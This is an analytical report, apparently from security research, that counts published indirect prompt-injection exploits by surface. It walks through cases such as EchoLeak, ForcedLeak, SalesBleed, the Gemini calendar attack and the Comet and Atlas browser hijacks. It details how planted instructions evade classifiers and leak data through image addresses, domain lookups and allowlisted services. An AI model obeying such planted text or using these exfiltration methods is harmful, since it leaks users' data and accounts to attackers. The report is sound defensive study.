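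An agent's capabilities affect which exploits researchers look for and publish. Brodt and colleagues say coding assistants draw attention because they can execute code and access sensitive credentials. Remote code execution, in which the attacker runs commands on the victim's machine, is the listed outcome in one case before 2025 and four afterwards. A product's capabilities can explain why someone attacked it without explaining which surface they chose. Two of the four later attacks, against Devin and Claude Computer Use, still entered only through a web page.

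The speed of some disclosures also supports the access explanation. Researchers demonstrated an exploit of Claude Cowork within days of the product's launch. They could hardly have attacked it sooner, so its absence from earlier periods is not evidence about whether attackers would have wanted to use skills.

Figures on the market for agents are consistent with this. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, 28 of the 53 agentic projects that OWASP tracks are coding agents, as are the five fastest-growing tools. When more coding agents are in use, more products read repositories and researchers have more reasons to test them. However, the list describes the market in 2026, and most of the developer cases are from 2025. The same figure for each year would be better evidence.

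The article also cites counts of security advisories, the notices that projects publish about flaws, as a sign that coding agents dominate. These counts are less convincing, because only two of the five projects listed, Claude Code and Roo-Code, are mainly coding agents, and they account for 33 of the 118 advisories. The workflow platform n8n has the most with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. An advisory can also concern an ordinary bug that doesn't involve injection.

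A competing explanation is that researchers' attention shifted, and with it the products they tested. The two explanations are hard to separate because researchers tend to test new products. A list of every assistant on the market each year, with the surfaces each could read, would help. If coding tools made up a far larger share of the products tested than of that list, researchers' attention would have to be part of the explanation.

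### A significance test would mislead here

The contrast between 0 of 11 and 9 of 21 invites a statistical test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables, asks how likely such an uneven split would be if the surface had nothing to do with the period. With nine developer cases among 32, the probability that all nine land among the 21 later cases is

P = C(21, 9) / C(32, 9) = 293,930 / 28,048,800 ≈ 0.010

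where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the equally unlikely or less likely splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.013. By the usual threshold of 0.05, that would count as a significant change.

The calculation is correct, but the test assumes a random sample and can't account for how these cases were chosen. Brodt and colleagues were writing about how attacks grew into longer chains, and they picked incidents they considered prominent. An early exploit that leaked a little text from a coding assistant may have seemed too minor to include, while a later one that took over the machine was an obvious choice.

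A small change in which exploits were selected would make the result statistically insignificant, even though attackers had behaved no differently. If the four researchers had also included two repository exploits from 2024, the comparison would be 2 of 13 against 9 of 21, and the p-value would rise to about 0.14.

The cases aren't independent either. Three of the nine developer cases come from posts in Rehberger's August 2025 series, and a researcher who has found a trick that works on one coding agent will try it on the next. Fisher's test treats each case as separate evidence. The comparison was also chosen after the data were collected, and with three groups and several possible cut-off dates, someone looking for a contrast will probably find one.

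A margin of error around the shares would have the same problem, because it would include the uncertainty from sampling but not the much larger uncertainty from selection. The plain counts, together with the recounts above under different rules, show more accurately how much the shares can change.

### Discovery dates and publication dates

The table by Brodt and colleagues mixes dates of different events. It gives the publication date for EchoLeak but the date of a later talk for AgentHopper. Two other cases are dated later than their cited sources. The paper dates the first Devin attack to August 2025 but its source to April, and it dates IdentityMesh to August although the source is from July. The Devin discrepancy may come from confusing the test date with the publication date, since Rehberger's posts on Devin appeared in August.

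None of these differences moves a case across the boundary at the start of 2025. The last case in the earlier period is dated December 2024, and the first in the later period is dated April 2025. Counting by discovery date could still move a case into the earlier period if its author kept it private for long enough. Among the cases with a known history, EchoLeak comes closest to moving, since Aim Labs had it working by January 2025.

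The split into two periods is therefore reasonably reliable, but a split by quarter would not be. AgentHopper's quarter depends on which date is used, and the Devin attack could move from the third quarter to the second. With so few cases per quarter, these shifts would be enough to create a false trend or hide a real one.

### An extension into 2026

The cases from Brodt and colleagues end in January 2026. One can extend the count without hand-picking cases by adding every indirect injection dated February 2026 or later in OWASP's tracker of agentic exploits and incidents. The tracker's maintainers accept entries independently of this count, and anyone can reapply the rule as the tracker grows.

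So far, the rule adds nothing. In mid-April 2026 the newest accepted entry was from December 2025, and a contributor, Arshi Chadha, had proposed one for February 2026. These results stay separate from the 32 cases above:

| Status in April 2026 | Indirect injections from February 2026 or later | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted entries | 0 | None |
| Proposed entries | 1 | Other: an editor extension |

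The proposed case is a tampered version of the Trivy extension for the code editor VS Code. It started AI coding assistants already installed on the developer's computer in their most permissive mode, with a prompt that had them collect secrets. Chadha first dated the case to March, then changed it to February to match the two days on which the tampered version was available, but either date satisfies the rule.

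Whether it belongs in the count is less clear. An outsider wrote the prompt and the user was the victim, which makes it indirect by the test used for Reprompt. But the attacker's code was already running on the computer and passed the prompt to the assistants itself, so no assistant came across the text while reading something for its user. Filing the case under developer content would add one to a group that is already growing, but "other" fits the definitions better because an editor extension isn't repository content, a tool description or a skill.

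The count under this rule reaches April 2026, so it doesn't cover May to November. The zero isn't evidence of a lull, because the tracker grows when people propose entries, which can be months after the incidents. All the incidents in ppcvote's May 2026 proposal were from 2024 and 2025. The three newest accepted entries in April were a demonstration of ransomware in a Claude skill, a coding tool that wiped a developer's drive by mistake, and a logic flaw in Cursor. None had the tracker's label for hijacking an agent's behaviour.

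Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The examples include Claude for Chrome and poisoned memory. Both would be relevant to a count by surface, but a tracker that stopped at December 2025 could not include them.

A different OWASP publication would have extended the count slightly further. OWASP's regular round-up of major incidents for the first quarter (OWASP, 2026) covers January 1 to April 11. Claw Times lists the round-up's eight incidents, of which only GrafanaGhost, an attack on the AI features of the monitoring tool Grafana, is described as an indirect prompt injection. The description gives no surface, so the case would go under "unspecified" until someone coded the original report.

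The list yields so few cases because it covers AI security failures in general, as the other seven incidents show. In one, attackers used Claude to help them break into Mexican government agencies, so the AI system was their tool and not the victim of an injection. In another, an agent deleted a user's inbox with no attacker involved. The list also includes a supply-chain breach through the software package LiteLLM and the exploitation of a code-execution flaw in Flowise, a tool for building agents.

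One injection among eight incidents does not fit well with Help Net Security's headline that prompt injection drives most failures of agents in production. The article bases that claim on OWASP linking injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents. This counts the categories in which injection can play a part, so it doesn't measure how many incidents began with one.

### The same codes on the Month of AI Bugs

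Rehberger's August 2025 series is a second list to code, with 29 posts chosen by one person for a different purpose. The codes below are based on the titles listed by Embrace the Red, Willison's summaries of the first 15 posts, and descriptions of the same attacks elsewhere, not the full posts, so this is only a partial check.

| Code | Posts | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 3 | Devin remote code execution, Devin port exposure, OpenHands malware |
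| Repository content | 3 | Windsurf SpAIware, invisible instructions in Jules, AgentHopper |
| Multi-surface | 1 | GitHub Copilot remote code execution |
| Not clear from titles and summaries | 21 | The remaining posts on injection |
| No injection established | 1 | The path-checking bug in Anthropic's MCP server |

Some of the seven assigned codes are inferences. The OpenHands code comes from the earlier version of the attack, against Claude Computer Use, which started from a web page. The Jules code comes from Willison's example, an innocent-looking issue that contains hidden instructions. Rehberger may well have tried other surfaces in both cases.

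If we count the GitHub Copilot attack in both groups named in its post, web pages and developer content have four posts each and workplace content has none. In the main table's later period, web pages had five, developer content nine and workplace content eight. The lack of workplace cases is expected, since 12 of the 15 products named in the series are coding tools and none is an email or office assistant. The more interesting result is that web pages appear as often as developer content even in this series. A coding agent looks up documentation and follows links, so an attacker can reach a programmer without getting anything into a repository.

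Both results are tentative because 21 posts remain unassigned. If just a few of those posts used the same surface, that surface would have the highest count. Willison lists web pages, GitHub issues, pasted bug reports and automated messages from Slack or Discord as routes for prompt injection, so some of the unassigned posts could involve workplace content.

The two lists also share cases. Five of the seven assigned posts describe attacks already among the 36, so only the OpenHands and Jules posts are new. Agreement on the other five would show that two people described the same exploit in the same way, not that two independent searches had found the same pattern.

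Classifying the full posts would fix the first problem but not the second. A stronger check would need a list compiled by people who had no part in the August series. That list would have to cover office assistants and browsers as well as coding tools, and give the surface for every case.

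## Email, calendars, chat, documents and business records

An AI office assistant searches a company's mail, calendars, chats and files, some of which contain text written by outsiders. Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on the user's mailbox, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Only employees can ask Copilot a question, but it may read an outsider's email alongside confidential files when it answers.

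*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) lists three conditions for such an attack, as described by the security firm Zenity: the agent reads records that outsiders submit, it can show links or images to the user, and its tools can reach sensitive data. Companies buy these assistants to read incoming material and look things up, so vendors have mostly addressed the links and images.

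Planted text has no effect until the assistant fetches it, and McHugh calls content that is never retrieved "a dud". An attacker therefore needs a way to plant the text and something that will make the assistant read it, and both vary among email, calendars, chat, documents and business records.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

Aim Labs, which found EchoLeak, needed only the victim's email address. Ravia, who heads the team, reports that anyone could send the email and knows of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack. The exploit is "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they did have to use Copilot at some point. Reddy and Gujral assume the victim is an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot to summarise mail or find information about a project.

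Retrieval was the first obstacle. Copilot gives the model material that relates to the user's question, and its selection method isn't public. Ravia reasons from a common design, without knowing whether Copilot uses it. In that design, software cuts each text into chunks and converts every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question and compares the two, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

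sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q is the vector for the question and c is the vector for a chunk. A score close to 1 means the question and the chunk are about similar things, and the system passes the highest-scoring chunks to the model. An email that fits in one chunk gets one score per question, and a longer email gets the highest score among its chunks.

Suppose, for example, that a chunk must score at least 0.85 to be retrieved. An email about training new staff scores 0.90 for a question about training but only 0.75 for one about sick leave, so it comes up only for the first. If the attacker adds a section on sick leave that scores 0.89 for the second question, the email comes up for both.

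Ravia calls this technique "RAG spraying". An attacker can send many emails on different topics or one long email that the system will split up, and Aim Labs chose the long email. The team first considered randomly altering characters in copies of the instruction, so that the model could still understand each copy but their vectors would be far apart. A test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, which convert text into vectors, supported the idea. The similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below that between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But the researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't work out which alterations would cover the most topics.

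The attack email looked like a set of staff guides, with headings for subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding, human resources questions and leave of absence. The same instructions appeared under each heading. According to Ravia, this was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how many ordinary questions would have triggered the attack.

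The email also had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions. Aim Labs addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia argues that filters will struggle with such messages, because injections can take many forms and good examples for training a filter are scarce.

Getting the data out took more work than getting the instructions in. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own, so Aim Labs looked for a way to make its answer carry the data:

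1. The researchers had Copilot write a link to their server, with the stolen data inside the web address. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed a notation that puts the address on a separate line from the link's text. The victim still had to click.
2. They replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click. Microsoft's page blocked this version, because it allowed images only from a list of approved domains.
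3. They searched the approved domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. One in SharePoint worked, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. One in Teams worked without any action by the victim.

The Teams service therefore delivered the data to the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it as a source.

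The instructions had Copilot pick the most sensitive item already in its input. That item could come from the conversation, from files Copilot had fetched to answer the question, or from details such as the user's name and organisation. What leaked therefore depended on what the victim had been asking about. A question about parental leave would probably have exposed less than one about a planned takeover.

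Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of an option to keep outside messages out of some Copilot answers, which would give attackers fewer ways to reach Copilot but make those answers less complete.

EchoLeak also shows why a count of exploits shouldn't weight them by severity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records two scores for it on the standard ten-point scale. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high).

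### Other email exploits

In the 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, described in *Trust No AI* (2024), the instructions arrived in a phishing email. Once Copilot processed the email, it searched the inbox for more sensitive information. The attacker could therefore choose what to look for, whereas EchoLeak took whatever the conversation already contained. But Copilot put the results into a link as invisible characters, and they leaked only if the user clicked it. Microsoft received the report in February 2024 and fixed the flaw in July.

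Morris II, from March 2024, showed that a malicious email could also spread from one assistant to another. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an email assistant that stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when it drafted replies. Their email contained an instruction to copy that same instruction into the reply, along with personal data from other messages. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could pass the instruction on again. Anyone with a user's address could start the chain. The researchers tested several commercial models, but only in their own assistant, so no vendor had a product to fix.

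ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can read a connected Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might leave no trace in the victim's browser or company network. ShadowLeak isn't among the 36 cases of Brodt and colleagues, though it is a well-known email exploit from 2025. Adding it would raise email from three single-surface cases to four, still short of the counts for web pages and repository content.

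Radware, the security firm that found ShadowLeak, published ZombieAgent in January 2026. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address, so Radware supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them in order. The instructions could arrive in an email or in a file that the user asked ChatGPT to read, which makes ZombieAgent a multi-surface exploit. A variant stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025.

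All of these attacks required a user to ask for something, but some agents act on each email as it comes in. In July 2025 Zenity built and tested a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. Zenity emailed the replica an instruction, and it replied with customer data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the result sobering but warns that security researchers often exaggerate. The test proves that an agent with this design can leak data, but not that McKinsey's own agent did.

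#### ReLeak, eighteen months after EchoLeak

On December 3, 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak. Each starts with an email that the victim doesn't have to open, and takes effect when an ordinary request from the victim causes Copilot to retrieve the email.

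According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), one attack sends data out through an image address, another through a link to a saved file, and the third through code. Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox, the closed environment where such code runs, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft patched one attack on September 17 and the others on November 11 and 15. Cato knows of no customers who were harmed. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

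ReLeak counts as one entry if reports are counted and three if attack chains are counted, with email as the surface either way. If each pairing of product and surface is counted only once, ReLeak adds no new entry, because EchoLeak and the 2024 attack had already used email against the same product.

### Public forms that feed business records

A company can also let strangers write to its database through a public web form. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores records of a company's customers, contacts and deals. Its Web-to-Lead forms save every submission as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, can then help staff process the leads.

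In ForcedLeak, which the security firm Noma published in September 2025, the attacker wrote instructions in the description field of a lead form. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead as usual, the agent followed both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions. It searched the CRM for sensitive information about leads and put what it found into the address of an image. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that Noma confirmed the leak with a server that logged the incoming requests.

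Salesforce had a list of domains to which data could go, but one had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5 (The Hacker News, 2025). Salesforce regained control of the domain and made its agents send output only to trusted addresses. The fix was in place by September 8, after a report on July 28 (Apostol, 2025, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*). The July report probably explains why Brodt and colleagues give an earlier date.

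#### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

In April 2026, Capsule Security published two attacks that placed instructions in form submissions. PipeLeak used a public lead form to attack Agentforce. ShareLeak used a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists, to attack an agent made with Copilot Studio. In both attacks, the agent processing the submission followed the instructions and sent company data to an outsider (CSO Online, *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks*, 2026).

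Capsule reported ShareLeak to Microsoft on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on January 15, 2026. According to Claw Times, Capsule found that the patch didn't fully prevent data from leaking. For PipeLeak, Salesforce fixed "the specific scenario described" and made agents ask a person for confirmation by default before taking actions by email. That would stop an agent from emailing records to a stranger unnoticed, but outsiders could still submit text through the form.

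The public records of these two cases are hard to use in a count. ShareLeak's CVE entry, as shown in Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), mentions only that an attacker without an account could view sensitive information over a network. It doesn't mention prompt injection or a form, so a coder relying on it couldn't record a surface. The entry appeared in January, but ShareLeak belongs in April if a disclosure has to describe a working attack. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, combines both attacks, but they need separate rows because they affected different products and different vendors had to fix them.

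#### SalesBleed

Five months later, Zenity's SalesBleed attacked Agentforce through the Web-to-Lead form again. It needed no confirmation because the agent put the data in a domain name instead of sending an email. A computer has to look up a domain name before it can connect, and the lookup reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so the data arrived even if no page loaded. The lookups evaded the control meant to remove untrusted addresses.

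Zenity's instructions made the agent collect company names and deal sizes. The firm points out that they could have made it collect anything its search tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce completed its fix on August 18.

Researchers used lead forms to attack Agentforce three times in twelve months. ForcedLeak sent data through an image, PipeLeak led Salesforce to restrict email, and SalesBleed used a domain lookup. After each of the first two fixes, researchers found another way to attack through the forms. The three exploits are separate reports but involve the same product and surface, so the total for forms depends heavily on whether we count reports or pairings of product and surface.

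This report does not add SalesBleed, ReLeak or the two Capsule cases to the 32 indirect cases from Brodt and colleagues. A search for attacks on office software will find workplace content almost by definition, so adding the results would inflate the workplace group.

### Calendar invitations, chat and shared documents

*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant through a calendar invitation. The attacker put the instruction in the title of an event and invited the victim. When the victim asked about the week's appointments, Gemini fetched the events and read the instruction in the title.

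In some versions of the attack, the instruction made Gemini wait until the user wrote something harmless, such as a thank-you, before using a tool. Brodt and colleagues explain that the delay gets round a design in which an agent makes its plan before it reads untrusted text and can't change the plan afterwards. By the time the user replies, the instruction is part of the conversation and can influence a new plan. Gemini's permissions extended well beyond the calendar, so the researchers could operate smart home devices and start a Zoom video call. They informed Google in February 2025, and Google had added defences by the time they published in August.

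Slack AI answers questions from a company's chat messages. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that a member of a workspace could attack another member by posting instructions in a public channel, even one the victim had never joined. When the victim asked Slack AI for an access key they had stored in a private channel, it retrieved both the private message and the attacker's message, then showed a link with the key in its address. The key reached the attacker only if the victim clicked the link. Slack first replied that searching public channels was intended behaviour, and later released a patch.

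The attacker in that case needed an account. PromptArmor pointed out that Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded files, so an outsider might attack through a document a member uploaded. The firm hadn't tested that route, so the case counts as chat and not as a multi-surface exploit.

GeminiJack, which Noma published in December 2025, showed that an outsider could plant instructions in a shared Google document, a calendar invitation or an email, all of which Gemini Enterprise indexed. When any employee searched for a related subject, such as the company's budgets, the assistant retrieved the planted text, searched other company data for the terms specified there, and put the results into an image address. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its underlying search system, a broader fix than most.

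In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Notion AI, the assistant in Notion, an application for notes and shared databases. The instructions were in hidden text in a CV. When the user uploaded the CV and asked Notion AI to update a list of job candidates, the assistant added an image to the page, with data from the list in the image's address. Notion asks users to approve the assistant's edits, but the browser loaded the image before the user had decided. PromptArmor published while the flaw was still unfixed, because Notion had closed PromptArmor's report as not applicable.

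ChatMate, from August 2026, places its instructions in a file. When a user asks Microsoft Copilot about the file, the instructions open a live channel between the conversation and the attacker, who can then send new prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next (Lahav, 2026, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*). An attacker using EchoLeak had to decide everything in advance and got one item for each retrieval. Lahav calls ChatMate the first publicly documented attack of this kind. Brodt and colleagues already list the ZombAI attack, in which ChatGPT repeatedly fetched new instructions, but ChatMate's operator can also see the assistant's replies and adapt to them.

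### Who can write, and what makes the assistant read

| Exploit | Who could write | What made the assistant read it | What it then did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Anyone with the address | Processing the email | Searched the inbox and wrote a link | July 2024 |
| Morris II | Anyone with the address | Drafting a reply | Copied the instruction and personal data into the reply | No product to fix |
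| EchoLeak | Anyone with the address | A question on a matching topic | Put data in an image address | May 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | Anyone with the address, or the author of a file the user opens | A request about mail or the file | Opened prepared web addresses | December 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | Anyone, through a public form | An employee's request about the lead | Put customer data in an image address | September 2025 |
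| ShareLeak | Anyone who could reach the form | Processing the submission | Sent out company data | January 2026, reportedly incomplete |
| PipeLeak | Anyone, through a public form | Processing the lead | Sent out customer data | By April 2026, for the reported scenario |
| Invitation Is All You Need | Anyone with the address | A question about appointments | Operated devices and started a video call | By August 2025 |
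| Slack AI | A member of the workspace | A question on a matching topic | Wrote a link containing a key | August 2024 |
| GeminiJack | Anyone able to email, invite or share a file | A search on a matching topic | Put data in an image address | By December 2025 |
| Notion AI | The author of a file the user uploads | A request about the file | Put data in an image address | None at publication |

Email, invitations and public forms are the easiest surfaces for an attacker to write to. Of the eight single-surface workplace cases in Brodt and colleagues' collection, five used one of these: Morris II, the 2024 Copilot attack, EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the calendar invitation. The Slack AI attack required an account, and the Notion AI attack required a user to upload the file. In the remaining case, the Jira ticket used against Cursor, the attacker's access depends on whether the company lets outsiders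 open tickets.

Researchers have a reason to look for attacks that need no account, because the standard severity scale gives a higher score to a flaw that requires no privileges and no user action. ShareLeak was scored as requiring neither. The five cases may therefore reflect what brings researchers credit as much as what is easiest to attack.

Documents vary more than any other workplace surface in how easily an outsider can introduce one. A file in an internal folder may be open only to employees, so an outsider would first have to take over an account. A job applicant can expect a recruiter to upload their CV. Google also lets outsiders share a document directly with an employee, so in GeminiJack an attacker could deliver a document about as easily as an email. A count of "documents" includes all of these cases, and a separate column for how the file arrived would distinguish them.

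The easiest place to plant instructions isn't always the one an assistant is most likely to read. A planted email competes with everything else in the mailbox, so Aim Labs had to cover many topics. The topic matters less if the user asks for a summary of unread mail, but the email has to arrive at the right time. A calendar invitation avoids most of this difficulty because the attacker chooses the event's date, and a question about that day will probably retrieve the event whatever its subject.

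Forms are even better for the attacker because a company collects leads to act on them, so an employee or agent is likely to process the submission eventually. An uploaded document is also nearly certain to reach the model, since the user has asked about that file, but the attacker's difficulty is getting someone to upload it. Defenders who only restrict who can write to a store, or only improve the search, will therefore miss part of the risk.

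### Telling an email exploit from a document exploit

Reports often mention mail and files together, because office assistants search both. Four details usually settle the surface:

| Detail in the report | Email exploit | Document exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the instruction | The subject or body of a message | The text of a file, including an attachment |
| What the attacker needs | The victim's address | A user who uploads the file, or a way to share it |
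| What the assistant searches or opens | The mailbox | An upload, a drive or a shared folder |
| What the victim asks about | Mail, or a topic that matches the message | The file, or a topic that matches it |

An exploit's code depends on where the instruction was placed, and the other three details help when a report is vague about this. Attachments cause the most confusion. An attached file that contains the instruction counts as a document, as with the job applicant's emailed CV. If a report mentions a malicious email with an attachment but doesn't specify which part contained the instruction, the surface is coded as unspecified.

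The victim's request is the most useful supporting detail for locating the instructions, but it can mislead. ChatMate starts with a question about a document, which suggests that the document held the instructions. In EchoLeak, the victim might also ask about a document, but the instructions were in an email that Copilot would retrieve because its headings matched the question. The attacker wanted to steal the victim's files, which contained no instructions.

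An email at the end of an attack doesn't show that the attack started with one. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could send messages to its user's inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, images in it could leak links for downloading the user's files. This explains how the files could leak, but not where the attacker planted the instruction. Zenity's test of the customer-service agent used email in both directions, so the surface in that case is email.

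Later accounts can also place an exploit on the wrong surface. The Next Web, in an article on a different Copilot flaw, describes EchoLeak's instructions as embedded in documents that Copilot processed automatically. Ravia's report describes an email and includes the layout of its text. A coder who relied on the article would count EchoLeak under documents instead of email. The main count has three single-surface email cases and one document case, so that mistake would leave the two surfaces tied at two.

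EchoLeak is coded as email because the attack Reddy and Gujral describe starts from an email, although they allow the attacker to send "emails or documents" to the victim's organisation.

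## Web pages and links

Anyone can publish a web page, and on many sites anyone can comment on pages that other people already visit. The exploits in this section span the longest period in the report. During that time, AI systems gained the ability to download files, run programs and use the accounts their users were logged in to, which increased the harm a planted page could do.

### From a chat sidebar to running code

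Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat in early 2023 through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where the chatbot could read whatever page the user had open. They put instructions in an HTML comment, which is part of a page's code that the browser doesn't display. The instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, with no suggestion of how to do it. In one session a researcher, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans and work, and later offered a link with the user's name scrambled in the address.

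Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but not when similar text came from a web page. Willison (2023) linked to a demonstration of this on March 1 and called chatbots that read arbitrary untrusted text "a huge recipe for trouble". The test pages were local files, which let the researchers avoid publishing any injections. The tests therefore show that an open page could direct Bing Chat, but not that Bing's search would have found such a page.

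Rehberger then found a way to extract data, which Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes. An instruction in a user comment or an advertisement tells Bing Chat to wait two turns of conversation and then add an image whose address contains an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with any passwords on the page. Someone who could only post a comment could thus read the rest of the page as the victim saw it.

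Rehberger reported the flaw on April 8, 2023, and heard on June 15 that Microsoft had fixed it. As far as he could tell from outside, Bing Chat now loaded images only from a few Microsoft domains. EchoLeak later got around a similar restriction in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

In the ChatGPT Search case from December 2024, the harm was a misleading answer. The Guardian made a fake product page for a camera and asked ChatGPT whether the camera was worth buying. When the page contained hidden instructions to review the camera favourably, the answer was entirely positive, even if the visible reviews were bad. The newspaper gave ChatGPT the page's address, so this test also skipped the search step.

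According to ThreatCluster's *Researchers trick ChatGPT into prompt injecting itself*, Tenable's researchers later argued that AI vendors choose sources by measures such as search-ranking scores, which offer no security, and that attackers could get such a page found by building sites around topics their targets ask about. ChatGPT uses a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and SearchGPT has no direct access to the user's private information. But ChatGPT then reads SearchGPT's output, which can contain an injected instruction.

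Claude Computer Use, which Anthropic released in October 2024, lets Claude operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. That same month, Rehberger had it open a web page containing a one-sentence request to download and run a "support tool". Claude did both, and the tool was malware controlled from the attacker's server. The same attack worked on the coding agent OpenHands in August 2025.

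Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin, another coding agent. According to Willison, attackers could extract secrets through Devin's browser, its command line or images in its answers. In the two-page attack described earlier, the first page told Devin to serve its files from a local web server, and the second told it to open that server to the internet. Developers often run a site locally and then share it for a colleague to preview, so a model or filter that checks the pages one at a time may not flag either one.

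### Browsers that act in the user's accounts

An AI browser includes an agent that can read the open page, click, type and move between sites. Some companies offer the agent as an extension for an ordinary browser. Either way, the agent works with the user's logins to email, shops and company systems.

Browsers have long had a same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading data on another. The policy restricts the code in web pages, but an agent following injected instructions can open the second site as the user would. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, call such protections "effectively useless" against this kind of attack.

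#### Perplexity's Comet

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, a browser company that was developing a similar agent. In July 2025 they attacked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, through a Reddit comment with its text hidden behind a spoiler tag:

1. The user opens the Reddit thread and clicks a button to summarise it.
2. Comet reads the comment, goes to the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
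3. Comet starts a new login with that address, and Perplexity emails a one-time password.
4. Comet opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the password.
5. Comet posts the address and the password as a reply to the comment. The attacker can now take over the account.

Brave reported the attack on July 25. Perplexity released an incomplete fix two days later. A later fix seemed to work on August 13, but after publishing on August 20, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped attacks of this kind.

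Trail of Bits, which Perplexity hired to audit Comet before its launch, found much the same problem as Brave, a competitor with a commercial interest in Comet's flaws. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five exploits from the audit. Each sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker when the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page. In four of them, the attacker's page had instructions for Comet to fetch another page, supposedly to complete the summary or pass a security check. That page redirected to Gmail, so Comet copied the user's mail and submitted it as if it were part of the article.

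The remaining exploit used two pages, like the Devin attack. The first contained a fake user message authorising Comet to share personal data with the attacker's site, and the second contained instructions that relied on this permission. Another of the five, a fake warning, worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected them, Comet recognised the warning as fraudulent, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a product is safe.

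Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's later success suggests that Perplexity had closed particular routes without solving the general problem. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a similar case, in which a calendar invitation made Comet read files on the user's computer. Perplexity blocked the type of address that opens local files, and Zenity got past the block twice by writing the address differently.

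The audit also shows that publication dates can reverse the order of discovery. Trail of Bits demonstrated an exploit in April 2025, three months before Brave's attack, but did not publish until February 2026, six months after Brave did.

#### ChatGPT Atlas

Zenity attacked OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, through a comment on X. In the first version that SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes, the user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post. A comment under the post leads Atlas to the attacker's page, and Atlas then sends phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts.

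In the second version, Atlas fills an Amazon basket and changes the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's restrictions stop Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so Atlas asks Amazon's assistant, Rufus, to place the order. OpenAI acknowledged the report in January 2026. According to SecurityWeek, there is no easy patch because the exploit uses the product's main function, reading web content and acting on it across accounts.

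#### Claude for Chrome

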